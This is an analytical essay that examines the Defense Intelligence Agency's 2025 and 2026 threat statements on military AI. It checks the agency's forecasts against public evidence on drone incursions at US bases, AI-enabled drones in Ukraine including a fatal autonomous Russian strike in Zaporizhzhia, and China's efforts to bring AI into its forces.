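# The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2025 threat assessment on Chinese and Russian military AI

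## What the assessment said about AI, and how firmly

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is the US Defense Department's intelligence service. It studies foreign armed forces for American commanders, weapons buyers and political leaders, and has officers in more than 140 countries. Its director, who in 2025 was Air Force Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, also gives Congress unclassified accounts of the threats the agency sees. *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (Kruse, 2025), which he gave to a House Armed Services subcommittee, is 39 pages long. It covers subjects as varied as Chinese warheads and dengue fever, using information available up to 11 May of that year.

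The document is a "statement for the record", which means written testimony to accompany a hearing. It is easy to confuse with the Annual Threat Assessment, the yearly report of the whole US intelligence community, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The DIA also printed "2025 Annual Threat Assessment" along the top of its own pages. Kruse spoke only for the DIA, a military intelligence agency. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed him in August 2025. In spring 2026 the new director, Lt. Gen. James Adams of the Marine Corps, gave the same subcommittee the agency's next statement, so readers can see what the DIA changed within a year.

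### The judgments, page by page

AI is a minor theme in the 2025 assessment. The term appears on five pages: in the opening summary, in a passage on uncrewed systems (drones and robots in the air, on land or at sea), in the chapter on terrorism, and on both pages of the "Advanced Technology" chapter, which also covers microelectronics (chips). The table lists the judgments relevant to AI. Its last column shows whether each judgment describes the present or makes a forecast, and whether each forecast includes a word expressing probability.

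| Page | Judgment | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developments in AI and six other fields are rapidly transforming conflict | Present |
| 1 | Innovation will speed up and keep giving adversaries new ways to threaten US interests | Forecast, no probability word |
| 3 | The threat from uncrewed systems to US forces and territory "probably will increase in coming years" | Forecast, "probably" |
| 3 | As technology advances, uncrewed systems will gain more ways to watch and threaten US territory | Forecast, no probability word |
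| 3 | More advanced swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with one another) complicate the threat to traditional US defenses | Present |
| 3 | The merging of drone technology with AI, big data, connected devices and 5G will make the threat worse | Forecast, no probability word |
| 24 | ISIS and al-Qa'ida are trying to improve their weapons with commercial technology such as drones and AI | Present |
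| 37 | Advances in AI, biotechnology, quantum science and chips will continue to threaten the US technological lead | Forecast, no probability word |
| 37 | China is pursuing dominance in critical technologies, and its armed forces are striving to absorb them | Present |
| 37 | Russia wants advanced military technology, but sanctions and export controls are constraining its progress | Present |
| 37 | AI and other dual-use technologies have potential for human enhancement, human-machine integration, and biological and chemical weapons | Present |
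| 37 | Software, hardware and data suited to military systems will be key to fielding these capabilities | Forecast, no probability word |
| 37 | States are developing AI for decision support, surveillance and targeting, influence operations, cyber operations and more autonomous vehicles | Present |
| 37 | AI-enabled drones have been in wide use in Ukraine since 2023, and generative AI in influence operations | Present |
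| 37 | New open-source AI tools for biology improve adversaries' chemical and biological capabilities | Present |
| 38 | High-end chips underpin AI, and the United States and its allies keep a lead in designing and making them | Present |
| 38 | Export controls are slowing China, which has used older equipment and policy loopholes to close the gap | Present |
| 38 | Russia lags significantly and gets its chips by roundabout, costlier routes | Present |

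Twelve of these eighteen sentences describe the present. The other six are forecasts, only one of which includes a probability word. Another reader might classify the sentences differently, but the proportions would hardly change.

Kruse's chapters on China (pages 7 to 11) and Russia (pages 12 to 16) do not mention AI, though the China chapter gives figures for missiles, warheads and satellites. The closest references are a remark in the China chapter about satellites that feed the armed forces' command and targeting network and a sentence in the Russia chapter on the dramatic growth in Russia's use of drones. No sentence in the 39 pages links AI to China or Russia by name, so readers have to infer the connection. The table's entries on the two countries refer to "advanced technologies" or chips, and the sentence about AI-enabled drones in Ukraine leaves unclear whose drones they were. The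 DIA also named no AI system, company or military unit. On page 36, it described uses of AI without using the term, warning that facial recognition and "Safe City" camera networks will help adversaries track US defense personnel.

An omission from an unclassified statement is weak evidence of what the agency thought. Kruse told the subcommittee that more detail was available at higher classifications, and the DIA may have preferred to keep its details on AI there.

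### What "probably" commits an agency to

Intelligence officers have long argued about how much certainty a word should convey. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, describes a briefer discussing a foreign airfield. The briefer uses "almost certainly" for a judgment with about a 90 percent chance of being right, and may use "probably" for a less certain judgment about whether the other side will lengthen the runways. The DIA tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to *ICs Struggle to Express*, a history on the CIA's website.

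The current rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It ties seven grades of wording to ranges of probability:

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance or odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable or probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
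| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" and "probably" therefore mean the same thing, but they belong to two parallel sets of terms. ODNI requires any product that mixes the sets to include a note saying the terms are equivalent. The DIA mixed them throughout the 2025 assessment without including one. The directive also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Kruse gave no confidence level for any judgment about AI.

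ODNI defines "probably" as a 55 to 80 percent chance, so an agency that used the word exactly that way would see 20 to 45 percent of its "probably" forecasts fail. Showing whether the word was well chosen would therefore take many forecasts, and there is only one on AI. Analysts also may not follow the scale closely. A former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments told readers of The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework. That is one person's experience, but it is a reason not to read "probably" as a measured probability.

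The five forecasts that use a flat "will" are even harder to interpret. The word is more likely ordinary prose than a literal claim of certainty, which would go beyond the top of the scale, at 99 percent. The DIA was more exact about other subjects. In the same chapter, it wrote that quantum technologies "probably" will give militaries better sensing and decryption, and it reported outside experts' view that a code-breaking quantum computer is "unlikely in this decade". None of its statements about AI includes a number or a date, whereas on page 8 it estimated that China will have more than 1,000 operational nuclear warheads by 2030.

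### One forecast in full: drones and US territory

Kruse said the threat from uncrewed systems to both US defense interests and US territory "probably will increase in coming years." His reasons were commercial demand, better enabling technology, and the difficulty of telling what the operators intend. Two bullet points later, he listed AI as one of several technologies that will make the threat worse.

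ODNI asks analysts to make a forecast clear by addressing its likelihood, its timing and the nature of the outcome. The DIA's forecast gives a likelihood, but its only timing is "coming years", which sets no date after which anyone could declare it wrong. The outcome is a rise in "threat", which might mean more flights, more damage, better weapons or worse intentions. The DIA gave no starting figure to measure a rise against, and it named no actor beyond "hostile actors" and "a broad range of actors", which could include both Iran and a careless hobbyist. The third reason makes the forecast even harder to score, since officials who cannot tell what a pilot intends cannot easily separate a threat from a nuisance. A forecast that anyone could score would be something like "US Northern Command will probably record more than 500 unauthorized drone flights over American bases in 2026."

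Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending the US homeland, has released some counts, though they cover different periods and use different terms. In May 2024 a senior defense official spoke of two or three cases a week across all US bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drone Swarms Pose New Threat to US Bases, Official Says*. That is about 100 to 160 a year. Gen. Gregory Guillot, the head of the command, later reported 350 detections over 100 installations in 2024, in remarks that Air University, the Air Force's teaching institution, published. The command told Breaking Defense (2025) that there were 230 incursions between September 2023 and September 2024, and about 420 over roughly the same period a year later, a rise of 82 percent.

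The figures of 230 and 350 are consistent only if at least 120 of the detections came in the last months of 2024, after the period covered by the smaller figure. Otherwise the command was counting two different things. The 82 percent rise is also a poor test of the forecast, because the later period began in September 2024 and about two thirds of it had passed before the DIA's cutoff of 11 May 2025. Much of the increase had already happened when the agency made its forecast. Guillot told reporters he did not know whether the problem had grown or the military had installed more equipment that could detect it.

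There is no public total for 2026. In March, Guillot told senators in written testimony that troops had stopped more than 100 small drones at the southern border over the previous year, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. Northern Command says it thwarted a drone threat* (2026), but those drones were following border patrols, not flying over bases. The best-documented case dates from 28 February, hours into the American and Israeli war on Iran, when a mobile counter-drone kit stopped a threat over an unnamed "strategic" base. DefenseScoop reported that officials would not say how many drones there were or whether they were connected to Iran. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2026) that the command used the kit against several more incursions at an undisclosed base in the following weeks. As of December, the tallies were still largely classified or unresolved, according to Vincent's *AFWERX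 moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (2026). The only rate in that article was Guillot's old one of one or two a day, cited by the founder of a company that sells software for analyzing drone sightings.

The evidence from abroad is much less ambiguous. The DIA's forecast covered US defense interests everywhere, and the 2025 assessment does contain a baseline for attacks abroad, though in a different chapter. On page 31, Kruse counted more than 200 attacks by Iran-backed Iraqi militias on US and coalition forces since October 2023, with drones or with rockets and other indirect fire. The attacks killed three American soldiers in Jordan and had stopped in January 2025. Adams reported that the same militias claimed more than 500 attacks on US and partner forces within weeks of the start of the Iran war. The second figure is the militias'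 own boast, and neither figure separates drones from other weapons.

The war's casualties are a firmer measure. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six soldiers of an Army Reserve logistics unit at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and injured dozens more, according to a letter from Senator Tammy Baldwin (2026). The U.S. Army Reserve's *Fallen Heroes* (2026) confirms the place and the kind of weapon. In July a combined ballistic missile and drone attack killed two service members in Jordan (Simkins, 2026, *2 US troops killed, 1 missing after Iranian missile, drone attack*). Another died in northern Iraq the next day while troops were blowing up a downed Iranian drone (Scripps News, 2026, *US service member killed in Iraq during 'controlled detonation' of Iranian drone*). Pentagon data put the total at 21 dead and 865 injured by 19 October, without a breakdown by weapon (Richardson, 2026, *Latest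 Pentagon casualty report for Middle East operations against Iran*). Drones alone therefore account for at least seven of the deaths, and the combined attack for two more. Iran also destroyed US Navy facilities in Bahrain with missiles and drones on the first day of the war (Turse, 2026, *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases*).

On any ordinary reading, the threat did increase, but it is less clear that the DIA deserves much credit for predicting it. Most of the increase came from a war with Iran that Washington helped to start, and such a war was not among Kruse's three reasons. On page 18, the agency had written that Iran "almost certainly" would seek to avoid direct conflict with the United States, and that it "probably" would answer a US-led pressure campaign by expanding militia attacks on American forces in Iraq and Syria over the coming year. The second forecast specified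 an actor, a trigger, a place and a period, so the DIA was able to write a testable forecast about Iran in an unclassified document.

The counts also don't support the claim about AI, because none of them separates AI-enabled drones from other drones. The AI mentioned in these accounts is mostly used by the defenders, as in the infrared sensor in Northern Command's kit.

Adams repeated the drone forecast in 2026 with small changes. Adams replaced "probably" with "likely", which expresses the same degree of likelihood, removed commercial demand from the reasons, and added lessons from active combat zones. The passage includes no figures. ODNI's directive asks agencies to explain how a major judgment has changed and to avoid boilerplate, but Adams did not explain either change to the reasons.

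### The agency's later view of AI

In May 2025, the DIA described the use of AI in influence operations as established practice. Kruse wrote that propagandists had used generative AI to produce text, video, audio and photographs, and that states were developing AI to tailor influence operations and advance their cyber capabilities. Kruse did not name the states, and the passages on Chinese, Russian and North Korean hacking did not mention AI. Adams named some in the 2026 statement, writing that Russian hackers are building recent large language models and other generative AI into their offensive operations (p. 12). Adams wrote that this "probably" will help Russia automate attacks on US networks. The statement also says that North Korean hackers are using AI to automate phishing, and that they create fake résumés and use voice changers in job interviews (p. 16). The agency published no cases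 or numbers with these assertions.

The 2026 statement, written for the subcommittee's hearing on the 2027 budget, succeeds Kruse's and keeps much of its wording, but AI is more prominent. It now appears in the chapters on China and Russia, and the technology chapter has a new title, "Future Warfare and Advanced Technology Threats". That chapter makes the boldest claim about AI in either document, that it "almost certainly will be the most influential technology for future warfare". Adams's reason was that AI could enhance every aspect of military power, from command and surveillance to electronic warfare, drone swarms, logistics and the design of equipment. The agency was more cautious elsewhere in the chapter, describing the AI on Russia's drones in Ukraine as "limited".

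On ODNI's scale, "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent, so the DIA's stated position went in a year from no estimate of AI's importance to nearly the strongest one available. But the sentence is no easier to score than Kruse's, because the chapter looks 20 years ahead, "most influential" has no measure, and the argument rests on what AI has the potential to do. Many readers would agree with it without knowing what would count against it. Adams came closer to a checkable claim on page 31, where the DIA judged that militaries will probably build advances in the commercial AI models and hardware that help robots work in the physical world into their own systems within 10 years.

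## AI-enabled drones in Ukraine

Kruse wrote that AI-enabled drones had been "used widely in Ukraine" since 2023, and that states were developing vehicles "with higher levels of autonomy". The claim about Ukraine is the easiest of the DIA's statements on AI to check, because it describes past events. But "AI-enabled" covers both a drone that checks its position against a stored map and one that picks a target with no person involved, and wide use is much more plausible for some of these functions than for others.

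### What the software does, and why jamming matters

Many of the small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. The pilot's commands and the video usually travel by radio, and many drones also need satellite signals to find their position. A jammer drowns out those signals by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, wrote in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that portable Russian jammers protect a radius of 200 to 300 meters around valuable equipment, and larger ones disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones. AI helps mainly because an onboard computer can keep working when the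 signals fail.

Image matching lets drones navigate when they lose satellite signals. The onboard computer locates the drone by comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored satellite or terrain images. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones use this method to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometers wide along the border, usually on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. People choose the destination and plan the route in advance.

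Target detection software marks probable vehicles or soldiers in the video, and the operator decides what to do about them. According to CSIS, the usual recognition range in combat has grown from 300 meters to about 1 kilometer. An operator who finds a tank from that distance can commit to the attack before the drone comes within reach of a portable jammer. However, detection does not help the operator if the video link fails first.

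Terminal guidance, which the Ukrainian military calls "last-mile navigation", takes over once the operator has confirmed a target. The software tracks the target on camera and steers the drone into it, so the attack can continue if the radio link to the operator drops. Jamming can cut the link, as can hills and buildings that block radio waves when the drone descends. Terminal guidance also helps against moving vehicles, because commands and video can lag by two or three seconds.

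Autonomous target selection removes the operator from the last decision too. People send the drone toward an area, and the software selects which object there to strike, using categories it has learned to recognize. After launch, the drone needs no control link that an enemy could jam. Only this function meets the US military's definition of an autonomous weapon system, one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further human intervention."

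### Where real drones fall on this scale

The table lists the most advanced function for which each system has some public evidence.

| System | Side | Most advanced function |
|---|---|---|
| Lyutyi, long-range drone | Ukraine | Image-matching navigation on part of the route |
| VGI-9 and The Fourth Law's module, for FPV drones | Ukraine | Terminal guidance |
| ZIR, module for many types of drone | Ukraine | Target detection and terminal guidance |
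| Lancet, loitering munition | Russia | Terminal guidance |
| Geran, long-range drone | Russia | Image-matching navigation, and possibly more on versions with cameras |
| V2U, small attack drone | Russia | Autonomous target selection |
| Molniya, test version | Russia | Autonomous target selection |

The DIA's sentence probably gives the year 2023 because of the Lancet, a loitering munition, or drone that can circle over an area before diving on a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russian forces equipped it in mid to late 2023 with machine vision, software that stores an image of a target and follows it. But Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* treats the upgrade as a Russian claim without real confirmation. In footage from early 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle,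 then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

Later evidence on the Lancet is mixed. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) reports that one operator described switching on an aid called "Ira" for the final approach. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, credits the Lancet with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

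The V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone that regularly selects its own targets. In 2025, Bondar found that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", but in April 2026 judged that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian analysts had examined intercepted V2Us and found no parts for operator control, but enough computing power to run recognition software. The drones also flew through jamming, picked targets and used visual markings to coordinate in groups.

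The Institute for the Study of War had described what appears to be the same drone in June 2025. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert reported a group of six with differently colored wings on 18 May, a week after the DIA's cutoff, and Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists a two-way mobile-data link on the V2U, which might let an operator intervene. This does not fit the other evidence, but different versions of the drone could explain the discrepancy. The public evidence shows more clearly that a V2U can attack without an operator than how often it does.

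These small groups are also the closest thing to a swarm documented at the front. Bondar found no confirmed use of the more elaborate swarms that the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted since 2021, and Ukraine's experiments were still small in 2025. Evidence from the war therefore gives only modest support to Kruse's remark about "more advanced" swarms.

The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone. A Ukrainian defense adviser warned in October 2026 that Gerans were navigating by stored images of the terrain, as Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. In June 2025, Ukrainians had found a Shahed with a camera and an AI computer. Militarnyi says this equipment could be used for terminal guidance or automatic target selection. It isn't possible to tell from the hardware alone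 which of the two the drone performed.

Ukrainian companies sell much of their guidance software as separate modules that fit many kinds of drone. In 2025 a person still decided whether to strike, but developers were already working toward more autonomy. That May, a startup reported that its GOGOL-M, a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones, had flown its first autonomous missions. By summer 2026 Ukraine's armed forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov, cited in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation. Kruse's judgment that states were developing more autonomous vehicles has therefore proved correct for both armies, although almost any work on such vehicles would have confirmed it.

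### How common they were, and how often they hit

Three weeks after the DIA's cutoff, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had used AI drones on the battlefield "at scale", which seems to contradict the DIA's assessment. The disagreement is partly about what "widely" means and partly about what counts as AI-enabled. The institute did not count a drone with machine vision as fully AI-enabled if a person still had to identify the target, whereas the DIA gave no definition.

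If the DIA means a large share of all drones, the available figures suggest it is wrong. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 and built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that year. That is about half a percent. The 10,000 may be an undercount, because dozens of manufacturers were already using The Fourth Law's module, which was in serial production. For Russia, T2COM (2025), a US Army command, cites an estimate of up to 2 million small tactical drones produced in 2025, or about 5,500 a day. The 30 to 50 test drones launched daily would be less than 1 percent of that, though this leaves out Lancets and other drones with simpler AI.

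The sentence is accurate for May 2025 if "widely" means that both armies used AI on several types of drone. It describes 2023 poorly, because the main example then was a Lancet upgrade of doubtful reliability, and Ukraine did not demonstrate its own machine-vision drones until March 2024. By August 2026, terminal guidance had spread much further. According to Meduza, it was the only application of machine vision that had reached large-scale use.

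The best-known figure for effectiveness comes from Bondar's 2025 study, which found that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Bondar drew on dozens of interviews, not a trial, speaking with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several interviewees agreed on the numbers. Some of them had products to sell, and Bondar once advised the Ukrainian government, as Breaking Defense noted.

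The study sums up the gain as three to four times, but the ranges it gives imply anything from 3.5 times (20 to 70 percent) to 8 times (10 to 80 percent). The gain also depends on the pilot. Operators told Bondar that cheap FPV drones succeed on 10 to 15 percent of most missions, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. For a pilot who already hits half the time, a 70 percent rate would be only a 1.4-fold gain. The standard for success is also fairly loose, as soldiers expect these drones to land within a "reasonable radius", which usually means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weak point.

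A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years gave a much bleaker account in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 meters and that following moving targets was difficult. The manufacturer also said that it worked normally on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. Differences in cameras and software may explain some of the gap between this account and CSIS's recognition range of 1 kilometer. Bondar's figure of 70 to 80 percent probably reflects what good equipment achieved in favorable conditions, and it is now almost two years old.

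### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Russia launched waves of drones at Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. One was a Molniya, a simple fixed-wing drone that civilian engineers and volunteers first built in workshops before the Russian state paid for mass production. Its operators had sent it toward a gas station, but it failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the three people killed as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

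The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, relying on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The investigators had two main reasons for concluding that the drone chose its own target. First, they found no sign of a pilot. The drones carried cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator, and Ukrainian air defense detected no radio signals from the group of about six that included the fatal drone.

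The second reason was the computer. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers made by Nvidia that are not sold in Russia but are available on resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The software was unencrypted, so the team could read it. They found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of objects the drone was trained to recognize and attack, including equipment at gas stations. They inferred that the operators chose the station and the software chose an object there, probably the propane tanks. "Machines are making decisions to strike," Col. Serhiy Minaiev, the city's air defense commander, told the newspaper.

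The code is stronger evidence than the radio silence. The silence suggests that no pilot was controlling the drone by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates or trailing a fiber-optic cable would also be silent. A list of target categories, however, has little purpose on a drone that only flies to coordinates. The code still shows only what the drone was able to do, not what its software computed in the last seconds of flight. The drone never reached the tanks, so the choice of target remains an inference.

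Almost all of the evidence also comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed the module in each. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, which supports the claims about the hardware but not those about the software.

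It is also unclear how much the autonomous targeting contributed to the deaths. The drone hit a building it should have flown over, so the immediate cause was a flight error rather than a mistake in recognizing a target. A human pilot might have avoided the building. But people had already decided to attack a civilian gas station, and a successful strike on the propane tanks could have killed more people.

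Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Other cases may have gone undocumented, because investigators can identify such a strike only if enough of the drone's computer survives. Bondar's April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, though "casualties" can include the wounded. Militarnyi dates the Molniya trials in Zaporizhzhia to between May and July, and its 24 November survey of these weapons listed no later fatal case. As of August, there were no reports of deaths from Ukraine's tests in Crimea either.

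### How the DIA changed its sentence

The DIA had revised its wording a few months before the strike. In spring 2026, Adams wrote that Russia had used drones with "limited AI-enabled capabilities for navigation and target detection" in Ukraine since 2023. The new wording identifies Russia as the user, specifies two AI functions, adds "limited" and drops "widely".

Both sentences can be true, since "widely" describes how far the drones have spread and "limited" describes what each one can do. A simple function can spread quickly. The absence of Ukraine does not imply that the agency had changed its mind about Ukrainian drones, because the passage is about adversaries. The 2026 version makes a smaller claim that the earlier one already covered. Still, the DIA removed the word that outside figures most clearly challenged, and Adams did not explain the change.

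The choice of functions is harder to understand because it omits terminal guidance, the function most closely associated with the Lancet, unless the agency counted it as navigation. It also omits autonomous target selection, although Bondar published the judgment on the V2U that same spring. The DIA may have doubted the evidence or kept its view classified. The other US agencies seem to have been no more specific in public. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says that ODNI's Annual Threat Assessment that March noted AI's use in combat.

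### How much is due to AI, and how much to numbers

Adams put more emphasis on the number of drones than on their software. The 2026 statement says Russia had "dramatically increased the production and use" of uncrewed systems over the past year (p. 11). In 2025, Russia announced a new military branch for these systems, which the DIA expects will help it adopt methods learned in Ukraine faster and streamline training. The statement describes Russia as "transforming its military" with uncrewed systems, but using the war to "explore" AI (p. 30).

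Russia's plans also suggest it expects to need people for a long time. According to Bondar, it wants to produce 130,000 larger drones a year and forecasts demand for a million drone specialists by 2030, though both figures come from strategies that also cover civilian work. Private drone schools already spread new equipment and tactics faster than the official training system.

The most successful answer to jamming in 2024 and early 2025 was the fiber-optic drone, which carries commands and video through a cable that unspools behind it. Both armies adopted these drones, which did not involve AI and were simple enough to make in quantity. Russia gained an advantage with them from mid-2024, while its developers were still working on machine vision. The Institute for the Study of War reported that a year later Ukraine was racing to catch up.

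Drones of all kinds cause 70 to 80 percent of the casualties on both sides, according to Shekhovtsov's *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*. No public count shows how many of these casualties are caused by drones with AI, but the figures for Ukraine in 2024 allow a rough estimate of their share of hits. If all 2 million drones flew one attack each, the 10,000 with AI succeeded 75 percent of the time, and the rest succeeded 15 percent of the time, the AI drones would score 7,500 hits and the others about 298,500. AI drones would then account for about 2.5 percent of hits. Many drones do reconnaissance or never fly, so these totals are far too high, but the proportion depends only on the hit rates and the share of attack drones that carry AI. At the same hit rates, AI drones would account for half of all hits once they made up one in six attack drones.

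By this estimate, the number of drones and their human pilots explained nearly all of the effect in 2024. AI's share has probably grown since then, as terminal guidance has spread. AI also indirectly increases the number of drones in use. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, so an army can give more of its drones to people who would never have become skilled pilots.

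## China's effort to bring AI into its forces

In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were striving to integrate advanced technologies and "field disruptive military capabilities". The agency did not name AI in this judgment. The judgment is easy to confirm because any serious effort counts as striving, even if it produces no working weapon.

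On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the Politburo that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to the Indian news agency PTI. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that he also called for "decisive progress" in modernization and for the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, its centenary. The word "gradually" suggests Xi does not think the PLA has such a system yet.

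Chinese strategists call the goal "intelligentized" warfare. They expect the next revolution in war to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing, according to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). Machines would help make sense of the battlefield, speed up commanders' decisions, run uncrewed vehicles and manage supplies. The Pentagon found that in 2024 the PLA was still developing the theory and doctrine for such warfare and experimenting with different AI tools.

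### From purchase notices to combat

The PLA's progress can be judged by whether it has bought a system, shown it in public, or used it in an exercise or in combat. These steps need not come in order, since a manufacturer can display a weapon that no army ever orders. A purchase notice proves only that a unit wants a system, while combat tests the system against an enemy trying to defeat it. The table gives the most advanced step for which there is public evidence.

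| System | Most advanced step | Who made it public | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems built on DeepSeek or other language models | Bought, at most | PLA units, in purchase notices | A notice does not show delivery |
| Air-defense algorithm on the frigate Qinzhou | Bought | An official military website | None cited |
| Uncrewed aircraft and underwater vessels, September 2025 | Shown | China, in a military parade | The hardware, but not its software |
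| About 200 drones under one soldier, January 2026 | Shown | State television | None cited |
| Atlas drone swarm, March 2026 | Shown | State television | None cited |
| Robot dogs and drones alongside troops, August 2026 | Exercised | The PLA, in a video | None cited |

Purchase notices are a poor guide to what AI China's forces use. A supplier may never deliver what a notice asks for, and a unit may use AI without buying anything, because the Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its language models for free.

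Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an AI algorithm for the frigate Qinzhou. An official military website reported on 30 March that the navy was giving the ship the algorithm to cover blind spots when it defends itself against air attack. The website cited a state-run media report and experts who called the ship a "major leap in integrated combat capability", but the account includes no test results. Because the Qinzhou is already in service, the algorithm may be closer to real use than the more spectacular systems that China has shown on television.

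The parade is the best-confirmed item, because foreign observers could see the hardware. Adams wrote that it included uncrewed underwater vessels and drones able to fly from aircraft carriers, and that it mixed "fielded and developmental weapons", but he didn't say which were which. Observers can learn almost nothing about a drone's software from seeing it on parade. Two months earlier, the state arms maker Norinco had held a large live-fire demonstration of uncrewed and counter-drone weapons in Inner Mongolia, according to Morris and Gao (2025) in *PLA Watch*. The demonstration showed that the weapons can fire, but Norinco chose the targets and the conditions.

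A PLA institution used AI to test drone swarms in January, and state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones at once. Observers have documented groups of about six in Ukraine. It is unclear what the soldier's supervision involved. In civilian light shows, one operator also launches hundreds of drones, each following a preplanned path. A military swarm would have to divide up targets, replace lost drones and keep working when an enemy jams the links between them. The broadcast, as Defense News describes it, doesn't establish that the PLA's drones could do any of this.

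A research institute of the Chinese state electronics group CETC has made a similar point. In September it warned that people are easily impressed by "hundreds of drones flying together", according to Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. It proposed judging swarms on five capabilities instead, including survivability, situational awareness and planning. The institute also described China as moving from "isolated experiments and small-scale demonstrations" toward systematic deployment. A defense company has an interest in announcing that deployment is near, so the institute's admission that earlier work was limited is more useful than its claim of progress. On 25 March state television broadcast what it presented as the first complete demonstration of Atlas, a swarm system consisting of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle.

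Only one item reaches the exercise step. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), footage the PLA released in August, shows soldiers training with robot dogs and drones. The caption does not mention AI, and soldiers can steer robot dogs by remote control, so the ones shown may not have used AI. The Pentagon reports more broadly that AI and uncrewed systems "increasingly appear in PLA exercises and training", but its summary of AI developments does not name the exercises. Brigades are also testing ways to survive enemy drones. Analysts cited in The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) warn that duplicated work could slow them down.

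Nothing in the table has been used in combat. China's last major war was in 1979, against Vietnam, so even a very good system would have had no chance to be used.

### What other US agencies claimed

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), published two months before Kruse's testimony, was much more specific about China. It judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgment is modest, because "almost certainly", which means a probability of 95 to 99 percent, applies only to the strategy's existence and not to its success, and China's government had published a plan with a similar target in 2017.

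ODNI's more informative claim is that the PLA "probably plans" to use large language models to deceive opponents, create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". ODNI did not explain the last phrase. Three of the four uses involve deception, whereas China likes to show off drones and frigates. ODNI describes only a probable plan, which falls short of even the first step in the table.

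The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) described one real operation, in which "pro-China online actors" used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to stir up divisions over drug use, immigration and abortion. This is better evidence of AI in use than anything in the table, but ODNI did not say that the PLA was responsible.

Kruse repeated none of this, so the 2025 assessment contained less about Chinese military AI than the government had already made public. Classification may explain why the DIA left out other details, but it cannot explain why the agency omitted a claim about the PLA that US intelligence had just published. The DIA may have wanted to keep its technology chapter to two pages, or it may have left the subject to ODNI.

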